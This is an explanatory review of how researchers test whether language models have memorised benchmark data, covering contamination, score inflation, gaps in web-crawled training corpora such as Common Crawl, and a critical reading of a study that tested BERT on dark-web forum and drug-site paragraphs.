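# Using text absent from pretraining corpora to test whether language models have memorised their evaluation data

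## Why a test needs text the model has not seen

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. After the words "The capital of France is", it gives "Paris" a high probability and "purple" a low one. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that developers set by training. During training, developers run the model on text, compare its predictions with the actual text, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. The first and longest stage is pretraining, which uses a very large collection of text, called a pretraining corpus, that developers gather mostly from the public web.

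There are two common ways to pretrain a language model. GPT-style models, the family behind today's chatbots, learn to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in the corpus from the tokens before it. BERT-style models, named after a model Google released in 2018, learn to fill in gaps. The training software hides about 15% of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. Developers then fine-tune many models, training them further on a smaller set of examples for one task. To make BERT sort film reviews, for instance, a developer fine-tunes it on reviews that people have labelled as favourable or unfavourable.

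Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with an agreed way of scoring. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the method as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, allowing anything on the training set, and ranking models on the test set. The results can have large consequences. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links poor results on a 1987 speech benchmark to a long slump in AI funding, and a 2012 win on the image benchmark ImageNet to the boom that followed.

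The method works only if the test set stays out of training, which is hard to guarantee when the training corpus comes from the web. Benchmark authors publish their items online, other people copy and discuss them, and web crawlers collect those pages. The problem was already common by 2022, when *Data Contamination* (Magar and Schwartz, 2022) cited one audit of C4, a widely used web corpus, that found some test material from each of the five benchmarks it examined.

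A more recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems from public code repositories. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its researchers had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some problems. Google's model needed only a problem's ID number to do this. OpenAI compares this to giving students the problems and solutions before the exam.

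### Contamination, memorisation and inflation

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists four forms: the item itself, a paraphrase, the document behind the item, and later discussion of the benchmark. The less direct forms can matter too. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem statement did not require. GPT-5.2 supplied it anyway, drawing on the software's public release notes in its written reasoning.

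Memorisation, unlike contamination, means that the model retained specific training text and can recall it or answer from it. Score inflation is the change in the result that this retention causes. Contamination does not always lead to memorisation, and a model can memorise text without its score being inflated.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) show in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* that the effect of contamination can fade with further training. They trained small models from scratch on a corpus containing benchmark questions with their answers, each repeated between 4 and 144 times, and held out another 10,000 questions. With 7 billion tokens of training, four copies raised accuracy on the leaked questions by 5 percentage points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. When the leaked questions appeared only early in a much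 longer run, the smaller model's accuracy advantage disappeared after enough further training on other text. In OLMo-7B, a larger open model, four copies raised accuracy by an average of 17 points, and continuing for 13% of the remaining training time removed 87% of that gain.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment and also finds forgetting, except that a statistically significant gap remained for questions with 144 copies. It reports that the original experiment had the same remaining gap. The suspected cause is that the groups of questions were not equally hard initially.

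The clearest evidence that a model can memorise test data without inflating its score comes from Magar and Schwartz. They pretrained BERT on Wikipedia mixed with labelled examples from SST-5, a task in which the model rates the sentiment of a sentence on a five-point scale. The corpus included half of the test examples. To measure memorisation, they hid the labels before fine-tuning and checked how much more often the model could fill them in for test examples it had seen than for those it had not. They defined exploitation as the difference in task accuracy between the two halves after fine-tuning. With 600 million tokens of Wikipedia and 100 copies of the task data, memorisation was 15% but exploitation was less than 1%. In a smaller corpus with 200 copies, the figures were 60% and almost 40%.

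In one of their results, however, exploitation exceeded measured memorisation, reaching 17% when the leaked examples came early in pretraining. Filling in a hidden label is a strict test of recall, and a model can fail it even when the leaked examples have raised its score. An auditor who cannot get a model to recite a test item has therefore not shown that its score is unaffected by leakage.

### The score the model would have had

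Inflation is the score after exposure minus the score that the same model would have had without it. For a test of n items, let eᵢ be 1 if the model answers item i correctly and 0 if not, and let uᵢ be the same for the model as it would have been had the test never leaked. Then

inflation = (1/n) × Σ (eᵢ − uᵢ).

Anyone who can run the model can measure the first term, but nobody can measure the second for a model trained only once, because each item either was in that model's corpus or was not. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in terms of a medical trial, with training on a text as the treatment and the model's later performance on that text as the outcome. Researchers cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference.

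Examining a model's answers more closely does not show whether it has memorised them. Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* that a confident correct answer can come from an easy item or from a hard item that leaked. Overall scores are ambiguous in the same way. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model fine-tuned on a small clean dataset averaged 42.5% on six reasoning benchmarks. Fine-tuning on a mix of clean data and three copies of the benchmarks gave 53.3%, and fine-tuning on a very large clean dataset gave 61.2%. A ten-point rise alone therefore does not show whether a model trained on leaked answers or on more clean data.

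With enough computing power, researchers can estimate the missing term by training many models. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, using a random quarter of the documents for each model. About 100 models were therefore trained on any given document, and about 300 were not. They measured memorisation as the difference between the two groups' average accuracy at predicting the document's tokens. A news item in capital letters scored 0.65, so the models trained on it were far better at predicting it than the others. Stock-market notices that followed a common template scored about 0.04, because models not trained on one notice had been trained on others almost identical to it.

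Training the largest models repeatedly is out of reach because even one run costs a great deal. Lesci and colleagues add that averaging over many training runs describes a type of model rather than the particular model whose score is in doubt. The practical alternative is to estimate how that model would have scored on the leaked items without the leak, by testing it on text it has not seen and on which it should do equally well.

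Suppose 300 of a test's 1,000 items leaked into the model's training data. The model answers 60% of the clean items correctly and 90% of the leaked ones. Without the leak, it would have answered 60% of those correctly too.

| Items | Number | Correct | Correct without the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 700 | 420 | 420 |
| Leaked | 300 | 270 | 180 |
| All | 1,000 | 690 (69%) | 600 (60%) |

The model scores 69% but would score 60% without the leak, so the leak inflates its score by 9 points. Of its 270 correct answers on leaked items, 180 would have been correct anyway and the other 90 are due to the leak.

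The figure of 180 is open to doubt because it assumes that the leaked items are as hard as the clean ones. If they were easier, and the model would have answered 85% of them correctly without the leak, its true score would be 67.5% and the inflation only 1.5 points. If they were harder, and it would have answered only 20% correctly, its true score would be 48% and the inflation 21 points. The observed results would be the same in all three cases: 69% overall, 60% on clean items and 90% on leaked ones.

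Differences of this size appear in real models. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used Hubble, a set of paired models from Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025). The two models in each pair had the same training, except that one was also trained on test items, so the other's score estimates what that model would have scored without them. The team built 500-question tests from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, with 30% of each test leaked in 64 or 256 copies. The raw score was off by 13.1 points when the leaked items were a random sample, 0.5 when they were easy and 29.2 when they were hard. The most such a leak could add is 30 points. Giving less weight to items a detector flagged as leaked still left an error of 22.3 points in the hard case, because the remaining items were easier than the test as a whole.

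### Four uses and two conditions

The most direct way to use unseen text is as the test itself. If the model had no access to the items, memorising them cannot have inflated its score. For this reason, professionals privately write the tasks for OpenAI's GDPval benchmark. Other researchers look for existing text that web corpora miss. One study tested BERT on text from the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only through special software.

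Unseen text can also serve as a comparison for a test that the model is suspected of having memorised. A researcher assembles new items that resemble the old ones, gives both sets to the model, and uses the drop in score from old to new to estimate how much the old score was inflated. In the worked example, the model would score 60% on a good comparison set, which would show that the old score was inflated by 9 points.

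A third use is building detectors. Membership inference tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data, for example from the probability the model assigns to it. A detector's raw score means little without knowing how it scores members (texts that were in the data) and non-members (texts that were not). Unseen text provides the known non-members. In simulations by Wei, Li and colleagues, simple detectors needed only about ten examples whose membership status was known.

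Unseen text serves as the control group in an experiment. Magar and Schwartz, for example, kept half of the SST-5 test examples out of pretraining. If the training items are chosen at random, the seen and unseen items should differ on average only in whether the model was trained on them.

All of these uses require text that is truly absent from the model's training data, and excluding one particular item is not enough to ensure this. Bordt and colleagues found that every commonly used benchmark they examined contained near-duplicate questions, or questions whose background text revealed the answer to another question. They had to filter these out before their held-out set was truly held out.

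Rewording an item does not rule out memorisation either. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares performance on benchmark items and on paraphrases of them, on the reasoning that a model with the real skill should do equally well on both. This comparison catches a model that depends on the exact wording, but it can miss one that has retained the answer. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) deliberately leaked the answers to new programming tasks, and scores rose by an average of 6.3 points on both the original tasks and their paraphrases. The leaked material linked a code to the correct option, and the paraphrases left that link intact. Whether a text counts as unseen therefore depends on the model and on how similar another text must be to count as the same.

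The text must also be comparable in every other respect that affects the score. New items may be harder than the old ones, or differ in topic, date or style, and a model can do worse on them for any of these reasons without having memorised anything. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift. It can arise even within a single dataset. Lesci and colleagues note that developers sometimes remove duplicates from the training portion but not from the held-out portion, so the two no longer match.

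It can be hard to find text that is both absent from the pretraining corpus and comparable in difficulty to the benchmark. Text from an unusual source is more likely to be absent from a web corpus, but it is also more likely to differ from the benchmark in ways that make it easier or harder. New questions written in the style of an old benchmark are easier to compare with it, but they are more likely to closely resemble text in the corpus.

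## What corpora built from the web leave out

Some text never reaches the web, and text that does can be lost at any stage between publication and the final training mix. Most corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web addresses about once a month. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, trace the web text behind GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM to this archive and point out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

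### What a crawler can reach

A crawler is a program that downloads pages and follows the links on them to find more. The surface web consists of the pages it can find this way, which anyone can open without a password. The deep web is the part of the ordinary web that links alone do not reach, such as private accounts, articles behind paywalls and records that appear only after a search. The dark web requires special software. Its best-known part is the onion sites, which run on Tor, a network that passes traffic through several computers to hide who is visiting what. An ordinary crawler cannot look up an onion address.

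Common Crawl also misses most of the surface web. In *CC as % of the web?*, Allison (2025) asked the archive's mailing list what share of the open web it covers. Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places", because servers can generate any number of pages on request. Rich Skrenta of Common Crawl said each crawl samples the addresses discovered so far and is "by no means comprehensive". The sampling favours well-linked sites and limits the number of pages taken from each.

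A page that is absent from one snapshot may still be in the archive. As Common Crawl (2026) explains, the crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change, so it may have stored a page years ago and skipped it since. Paris and colleagues model crawling as repeated sampling from a changing population. Suppose each crawl captures a share c of the live pages, and a share α of pages survives to the next crawl. The chance that the crawler captures a page at least once before it disappears is then

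c + c·α(1 − c) + c·[α(1 − c)]² + … = c / (1 − α(1 − c)).

With c = 0.25 and α = 0.9, for example, one snapshot would hold a quarter of the live pages, but the archive would eventually hold 77% of all pages. Real pages do not all have the same chance of being captured. No single pair of values fitted Common Crawl's record of domains, so the team added a stable core of well-linked sites that every crawl captures. The crawler captures the remaining pages, including obscure ones, only some of the time.

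Even a captured page may be incomplete. Until March 2025, Common Crawl cut files off at 1 MiB, about a million characters of plain English text. The limit is now 5 MiB. Common Crawl also stores only a server's first response, while many modern pages load much of their content through further requests.

### Sites that turn crawlers away

Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask specific crawlers not to visit specific pages. The file cannot block a crawler, but Common Crawl obeys it. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers grew from covering almost none of the tokens in widely used training corpora to covering more than 5% of them, and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

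*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) is the newest measurement and covers ordinary sites as well as popular ones. Lawenda crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026, using domain lists from Common Crawl. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% of German sites to 3.82% of Czech ones. Rates are much higher among prominent sites. Lawenda cites Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, and Fletcher's finding that 48% of top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

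Lists from Common Crawl undercount opt-outs because they omit sites that block its crawler. To measure the error, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry and found that the Common Crawl list missed about a third of the opt-outs. The list, which came from three months of crawls, included only 2,254 of the sampled domains, although 7,787 responded when contacted, so it held at most 29% of the reachable Slovak sites.

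A site's opt-out is weak evidence that its text is absent from a corpus. Most Czech and Slovak opt-outs only state that the owner does not permit AI training, which does not stop a crawler from fetching the page. Among sites that name particular crawlers, only 18% to 53%, depending on the country, block Common Crawl's. Blocking a crawler also does not remove earlier snapshots, so a newspaper that blocked crawlers in 2023 may still have ten years of articles in the archive.

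Crawlers can ignore a robots.txt file more easily than a block by a network company. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic, began asking owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes the change as blocking by default, and reports that in the following six months nearly seven times as many sites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search crawlers.

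*Infini-News* (2026) notes that Common Crawl's news collection lacks paywalled articles and that many publishers began blocking its crawler in late 2023. Lawenda cites another study in which 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Blocked news articles may therefore differ in quality, as well as exposure, from the news a model was trained on.

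### What corpus builders discard

A crawled page still has only a small chance of reaching a model's training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents each step in building Dolma 3, the corpus the Allen Institute for AI used for its Olmo 3 models. The builders started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots from mid-2013 to the end of 2024.

| Stage | Web documents left | What the stage removes |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion | Page code, menus and other non-text material |
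| Rule and language filters | 38.7 billion | Very short or long, symbol-heavy, repetitive and non-English pages |
| Exact deduplication | 12.8 billion | Identical copies |
| Near-duplicate removal | 9.8 billion | Near-copies, including older versions |
| Repeated-passage removal | 9.7 billion | Boilerplate within pages |
| Mixing | 3.15 billion | Low-scoring pages and surplus topics |

Extraction turns a page's code into plain text, and the choice of software affects how much text remains. *AICC* (2025) compares two extraction methods. After identical filtering, one left 372 billion tokens and the other 317 billion.

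In Dolma 3, limits on page length removed about 40% of the initial pool, rules against excessive symbols 22%, and rules against internal repetition 13%. The English filter removed only 2.4%, but it ran after other filters had removed nearly four-fifths of the pool, so this figure understates how much non-English text was discarded. The filter in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) keeps Chinese pages as well as English ones, and the corpus in *K2-V2* (2025) adds 203 billion words of Arabic, as well as Wikipedia in more than 300 languages.

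Deduplication removes about three-quarters of the remaining pages but little distinct text, because it keeps one copy of each page. Two pages count as near-copies if they share at least about 80% of their short word sequences. The pipeline keeps the version with the latest crawl date, so the corpus may include a revised page but not the earlier version.

Mixing determines how much of each kind of text the model trains on. The builders sorted pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, left out the lowest-scoring text and repeated the best up to seven times. Only about a third of the distinct pages contributed any text to training. Finding a page in Common Crawl therefore does not show that a model trained on it. Searching the final corpus is a better check where developers publish it.

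Developers filter web text too differently for text discarded from one model's training data to count as unseen by another model. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the developers of the earlier OLMo 2 kept the top 10% of their filtered web pages by quality score. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports a filter that keeps roughly 25% of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. K2-V2's developers selected 22% of their web documents as high-quality but also trained on the broader collection.

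Discarded pages also tend to make poor comparison text. Dolma 3's quality classifier learned from good examples that included chatbot conversations and explanations written for Reddit users, and from bad examples that were ordinary web pages. Low-scoring pages are therefore likely to differ in style from the clear questions and answers that make up most benchmarks.

### Text that stays off the public web

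Web corpora miss printed works that nobody has scanned. Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, worked with a 1981 grammar of Kanuri, a language of about 9.7 million people in and around Nigeria. They found no digital version, so they scanned its 373 pages, converted the images to text and corrected the errors by hand. They infer that the models they tested had not trained on the book. Google Translate had supported Kanuri since 2024, however, and a model that has not seen a book can still know its subject from other sources.

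Private documents and code are missing because their owners keep them off public sites. Some personal documents do end up on public servers, and careful developers remove them. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute collected 238 million PDFs, mostly from academic sites, without bypassing paywalls. It then used language models to find personal information in document types not meant for the public, such as bank statements, and removed 4.9% of the PDFs remaining at that stage.

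Code corpora omit private repositories and often many public ones. OLMo 2's code came from public repositories with permissive licences and at least two stars (marks of approval from other users). An obscure public project may be missing from that corpus, but anyone can copy it into another. A company's internal code is harder to obtain and closely resembles the material in programming benchmarks.

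### Kalamang, a language with almost no web text

The world has more than 7,000 languages, and most have too little text to train a translation system. Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, became the standard example of these through Machine Translation from One Book, a benchmark that Garrett Tanzer and colleagues introduced in 2023. It tests whether a model can translate between Kalamang and English using reference material in its prompt. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the material as a grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences. The original test had 50 sentences in each direction.

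The benchmark scores translations with chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Shaw and colleagues report that the score in the original work was 45.8 from English into Kalamang, while a person who learned from the same material scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take the whole grammar book in its prompt, later scored 59.1. These results suggested that a model could learn a new language from a grammar book much as a linguist would.

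Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested which parts of the book were responsible by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash its translated examples and its grammatical explanations separately. Their scores use chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts word matches, so they are not directly comparable with the original scores.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
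|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book's text but account for nearly all the gain. The whole book still scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone for translation into Kalamang, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when the team laid the examples out more clearly, with word-by-word glosses. The number of test words that appeared in the prompt predicted the scores well. A small translation model fine-tuned on the examples scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

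Aycock and colleagues also question the comparison with a human translator. The person may have learned from the test sentences while translating them, and in the Gemini evaluation the same person rated both their own translations and the model's.

Later studies also found that grammar helps translation less than other reference material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to translate other languages using reference material, then tested it on Kalamang. With dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages, it scored 34.6 chrF into Kalamang. Leaving the grammar out of both training and testing lowered the score to 33.2, leaving out the sentences lowered it to 27.3, and leaving out the dictionary lowered it to 26.3. With no material, the model scored 17.0. *Understanding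 In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that grammar excerpts also added little for Manchu. Shaw and colleagues found that Kanuri grammar alone was better than no material but much less helpful than example sentences.

The low scores without reference material are consistent with models having seen very little Kalamang, but do not prove that a model has seen none. chrF also gives some credit to a wrong translation that copies a name correctly. Recall is an unlikely explanation for a good score on the benchmark, but much of what the benchmark measures is how well a model uses the vocabulary and examples in the prompt. A model's Kalamang score therefore cannot show how much memorisation raised its score on an English benchmark.

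Kalamang's absence from web corpora is also becoming less certain. The grammar book is free to download under an open licence, and researchers keep publishing work based on it. *SIEVE* (2026) omits example questions from its description of the benchmark to avoid leaking them.

### How gaps close

The simplest way for missing text to enter a corpus is through a copy. A reader may repost a paywalled article on an open forum, and a gateway site may make an onion page visible to ordinary browsers. Dolma 3's builders designed their near-duplicate removal step partly to catch documents copied across several domains. Blocking a crawler at the original site does not stop it from collecting copies elsewhere.

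Developers can also buy access to publishers' articles. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that the Wall Street Journal, The Times, the Washington Post and Le Monde blocked other crawlers but admitted OpenAI's because of licensing agreements. Their articles may therefore be missing from a public corpus but present in OpenAI's training data.

Some chatbot providers also train on users' conversations, so a private contract or unpublished exam may become training data after a user pastes it into a chat. Researchers who send a secret test to a hosted model run the same risk unless the provider agrees not to keep or train on it.

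Text written by other models is a less visible way for material from outside the web to enter training data. K2-V2's developers had a model write questions and answers about web documents. The resulting collection, including the documents, contains about 950 billion words. In the later training stage for Olmo 3, more than half of the 100 billion tokens came from sources the developers label synthetic. Where a useful dataset had no permissive licence, they generated new data modelled on it. They also used reasoning written by Google's Gemini, whose training data is not public. A fact or test answer that Gemini learned from a private source could reach Olmo this way, and a search of Common Crawl would not reveal it.

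Finally, developers pay professionals and specialist firms for material to use in post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. This can include expert questions with worked answers, or code that was never public. Outsiders rarely know what a developer has bought, so even with a complete copy of the pretraining corpus, they could not confirm that a model had never been trained on a particular text.

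For a model trained mainly on public web text, private work documents and code offer the best combination of likely absence from the training data and similarity to ordinary tests. However, their owners often cannot let others check the results. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Kind of gap | Certainty of absence | How long it lasts | Comparability to ordinary tests |
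|---|---|---|---|
| Onion sites | Medium to high, if no surface copy exists | Until someone copies or publishes the text | Low: unusual subjects and style |
| Pages behind logins and paywalls | Medium: licences and reposts are hard to trace | Until a sale or repost | High for news and professional writing |
| Pages barred by robots.txt | Low: older snapshots and other crawlers may have them | Uncertain: owners can change the rules or sell access | High |
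| Pages that filters drop | High with the full training data, otherwise low | Often one model: the next may use other filters | Low to medium: filters favour text that resembles tests |
| Print that nobody has digitised | High | Until the first public scan | Medium: edited prose, but often old or specialised |
| Languages with little written record | Medium to high | Often years, though each publication narrows the gap | Low: mostly tests use of supplied material |
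| Private documents and code | Medium to high, if the owner controls all copies | Until a leak, sale or upload | High for programming and office work |

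## Testing BERT on text from the dark web

An ordinary crawler cannot open onion sites, so their text should be rare in corpora built from the web. Ranaldi, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2022), in *The Dark Side of the Language*, tested BERT and similar models on paragraphs from these sites. They suspected that such models do well on standard tests partly because many of the test sentences appeared in the pretraining data. This overlap might help a model even if the pretraining data included none of the answers.

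Ranaldi and colleagues, whose team includes Zanzotto, gave the example of a task built from dialogue in plays. Zanzotto and Ferrone (2017) created it in *Have you lost the thread?* to study how software could separate the conversations in a mass of messages. They used plays because real messages are private. In a later version, a model reads two snippets and decides whether the second continues the first. BERT's F1 score on this version was 88.4. F1 is a kind of average of two percentages: how many of the pairs the model accepts are real continuations, and how many of the real continuations it accepts. Ranaldi and colleagues thought the score astonishing for a task that people find hard, and suggested that the plays may have been among the books BERT trained on.

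The evidence for this is weak. The score comes from *SuperGLUE* (2019), which introduced a benchmark of language tasks but left out the theatre task after trying it. BERT scored 88.4 on a version of the data with equal numbers of continuations and non-continuations, but 51.9 on the original data, where 90% of pairs are non-continuations. Much of this difference comes from the change in proportions. A model that judges 88.4% of each kind correctly would score 88.4 on balanced data. In 100 pairs from the original data, it would accept about 9 of the 10 continuations but also about 10 of the 90 non-continuations, for an F1 of about 60. *SuperGLUE* also gives no human score for the task, which it describes as challenging for people because the snippets had little context and came from plays in early English.

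BookCorpus, which BERT trained on alongside Wikipedia, is unlikely to contain old plays. It consists of free, self-published books of at least 20,000 words from Smashwords. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined a copy with 7,185 different books in 16 genres. Romance made up about a quarter of the files, and none of the genres was drama. A few plays could still be in a category such as "Literature", and Wikipedia quotes some famous scenes, but Ranaldi and colleagues did not look for them.

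BERT's training method offers a simpler explanation. Besides filling in hidden words, BERT learned to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text. This exercise, known as next sentence prediction, is almost the same as the theatre task, so BERT had trained on the task's format throughout pretraining, whether or not its pretraining data included any plays.

### Paragraphs from drug sites and forums

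The question is still a good one despite the weak example, and the dark web offered a way to test it. The test used paragraphs from DUTA-10k (Darknet Usage Text Addresses), a collection of text from 10,367 onion sites that researchers had sorted by subject. For some subjects, they had also labelled each site's activity as legal or illegal.

Choshen, Eldad and colleagues (2019), in *The Language of Legal and Illegal Activity on the Darknet*, turned two of these subjects, drugs and forums, into classification tasks. The legal drug sites mostly sell medicines, while the illegal ones mostly serve recreational users. Legal forums often discuss web design and other technical matters, and illegal ones cover cybercrime, narcotics and racism. For comparison with the surface web, the team added eBay item descriptions found by searching for words such as "marijuana" and "weed". They removed buttons,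 encryption keys and web addresses from all the pages, and dropped any paragraph that differed from another only in its numbers. They then chose 571 paragraphs of each kind.

Ranaldi and colleagues used these sets of 571 samples for four tasks:

- telling eBay listings from legal drug pages;
- telling legal from illegal drug pages;
- telling legal from illegal forums;
- telling legal from illegal forums after training only on drug pages.

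The classes are the same size, so guessing is about 50% accurate. In the final version of the study, the team split the data at random five times, using 70% for training and 30% for testing, and averaged the results. For a pair of classes, each split has about 800 paragraphs for training and 343 for testing, so one percentage point of accuracy is three or four paragraphs.

### Transformers against simpler networks

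BERT is a transformer, a type of neural network that represents each word based on the words around it. Ranaldi and colleagues also tested a multilingual BERT and three other transformers. XLNet learns to predict words in many orders and was trained on far more text than BERT, including part of Common Crawl. ERNIE adds information from a database about named people, places and things. Electra learns to detect words that another network has swapped into a sentence.

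The team compared these with networks that use much simpler descriptions of a text. GloVe assigns each word a list of numbers, called a word vector, that stays the same wherever the word appears. Its developers derived these vectors from Wikipedia and news articles. To represent a paragraph, the team added up the vectors of its words, which discards their order, and passed the sum to a small classifier.

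KERMIT represents grammar instead. A parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, divides each sentence into a tree of nested phrases. KERMIT then converts this tree into a list of 4,000 numbers for a classifier. The parser's training text was about a million words from newspapers, while BERT's was 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. The team also combined GloVe and KERMIT in one network.

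The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows the results for training on drug pages and testing on forums.

| Model | eBay or legal drugs | Legal or illegal drugs | Legal or illegal forums | Drugs to forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, frozen | 65.3 | 64.6 | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| GloVe | 91.5 | 81.6 | 54.6 | 53.5 |
| KERMIT | 90.5 | 79.0 | 66.6 | 58.4 |
| GloVe and KERMIT | 93.5 | 83.1 | 66.2 | 54.3 |
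| BERT, fine-tuned | 94.4 | 84.4 | 65.2 | 50.7 |
| BERT, adapted without the test text | 95.4 | 83.8 | 71.0 | 51.7 |
| BERT, adapted to all the text | 97.4 | 89.7 | 72.4 | 55.6 |

A frozen model keeps its pretrained parameters, and only the classifier on top of it learns from the labelled examples. All the frozen transformers, including BERT, did badly. On the eBay task, the best of them, Electra, scored 70.2%, more than 20 points below GloVe. On both forum tasks, they all scored close to chance. In the 2022 abstract, Ranaldi and colleagues wrote that the simpler networks "largely outperform" pretrained transformers. They suggested that heavy pretraining might make transformers fit their pretraining text too closely to work well on new text.

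Fine-tuning removed most of this gap. When the team trained all of BERT's layers on the labelled paragraphs, accuracy rose by 29 points on the eBay task, 20 on the drug task and 13 on the forum task. Ranaldi, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2023) accordingly write in the abstract of the conference version of *The Dark Side of the Language* that the simpler networks perform "on par" with transformers, even after fine-tuning. The surprising result in the final version is therefore that BERT did no better than the simpler networks.

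Ranaldi and colleagues consider the frozen comparison the fairest, because the pretrained parts of GloVe and KERMIT are also frozen. However, BERT's designers meant it to be fine-tuned, and a frozen BERT may do badly on familiar text too. The simpler networks also learned a great deal from the labelled paragraphs. KERMIT's classifier, for example, has hidden layers of 4,000 and 2,000 units, with about 24 million adjustable connections.

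The fine-tuned scores are too close to rank the models. On the eBay task, BERT scored 94.4 ± 3.2, compared with 93.5 ± 1.5 for GloVe and KERMIT, and the reported ranges overlap on all four tasks. A further experiment suggests that BERT's results were unstable. Its score on the eBay task was 86.9% when only the last six layers were fine-tuned, 77.6% with the last eight, and 90.0% with the last ten. Unseen text would not explain why the score fell and then rose as more layers were fine-tuned.

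### Whether the text was unseen, and whether it mattered

Ranaldi and colleagues describe the sentences as "definitely unseen", but they did not search the pretraining corpora for them. They listed the corpora used for each model, such as BookCorpus, Wikipedia, news archives and Common Crawl, and noted that all of them came from the surface web. This is good evidence that BERT had not trained on the onion pages, but much weaker evidence that it had not seen the individual sentences elsewhere.

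One of the test paragraphs is "All times are UTC", which appears at the bottom of many ordinary forums. Others are offers of free shipping or questions about whether the customer has a coupon. The drug pages also contain stock descriptions of medicines, which pharmacies on the surface web could use word for word. XLNet's training data includes large web crawls, which may well contain some of these lines. The test also includes eBay paragraphs, which come from the surface web. A search of the training corpora would have shown how much of the test they contained.

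BERT's results are also hard to attribute to the dark web because its training data, which consisted only of books and Wikipedia, had no product listings or forum posts from the surface web either. A fair test of the team's explanation would need a matching surface-web task with equally few examples and equally noisy labels. If BERT did much better on that task, and the task's sentences were in its training data, exposure would be a plausible reason.

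The team checked whether style alone could explain the results by using bleaching, which replaces each word with features of its shape, such as its length, capital letters, punctuation and pattern of vowels and consonants. A classifier given only these features scored 81.7% on the eBay task, 79.1% on the drug task, 55.7% on the forum task and 54.8% when trained on drugs and tested on forums. GloVe and KERMIT together did better on the first three, so the team concluded that style was not enough. However, the classifier using only word shapes still beat frozen BERT on every task, by more than 14 points on both drug tasks.

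They tested the role of vocabulary by comparing GloVe's pretrained word vectors with vectors they trained on the dark-web collection. The pretrained vectors scored 3 to 8 points higher on three of the four tasks and did worse only on legal and illegal forums, so knowledge of words from the surface web was useful on onion sites. KERMIT's results suggest that knowledge of grammar from outside the dark web was useful too, since its parser was trained on newspapers.

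Text on the dark web nevertheless varies in style. Choshen and colleagues compared word frequencies in eBay listings, legal drug pages and illegal drug pages, and found that the legal and illegal pages differed about as much from each other as either did from eBay. They also found Wikipedia articles for 51% of the names on legal drug sites, 39% on eBay and 33% on illegal drug sites. A larger share of names on the legal onion pages than on eBay could therefore have appeared in BERT's Wikipedia training data, mostly because well-known medicines have articles.

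Choshen and colleagues had already found that neural networks did poorly on these tasks, and suggested that this was because the training sets were small and the vocabulary was specialised. Their best method overall was naive Bayes, which had no pretraining and used only which words appear in a paragraph and how often each occurs in each class.

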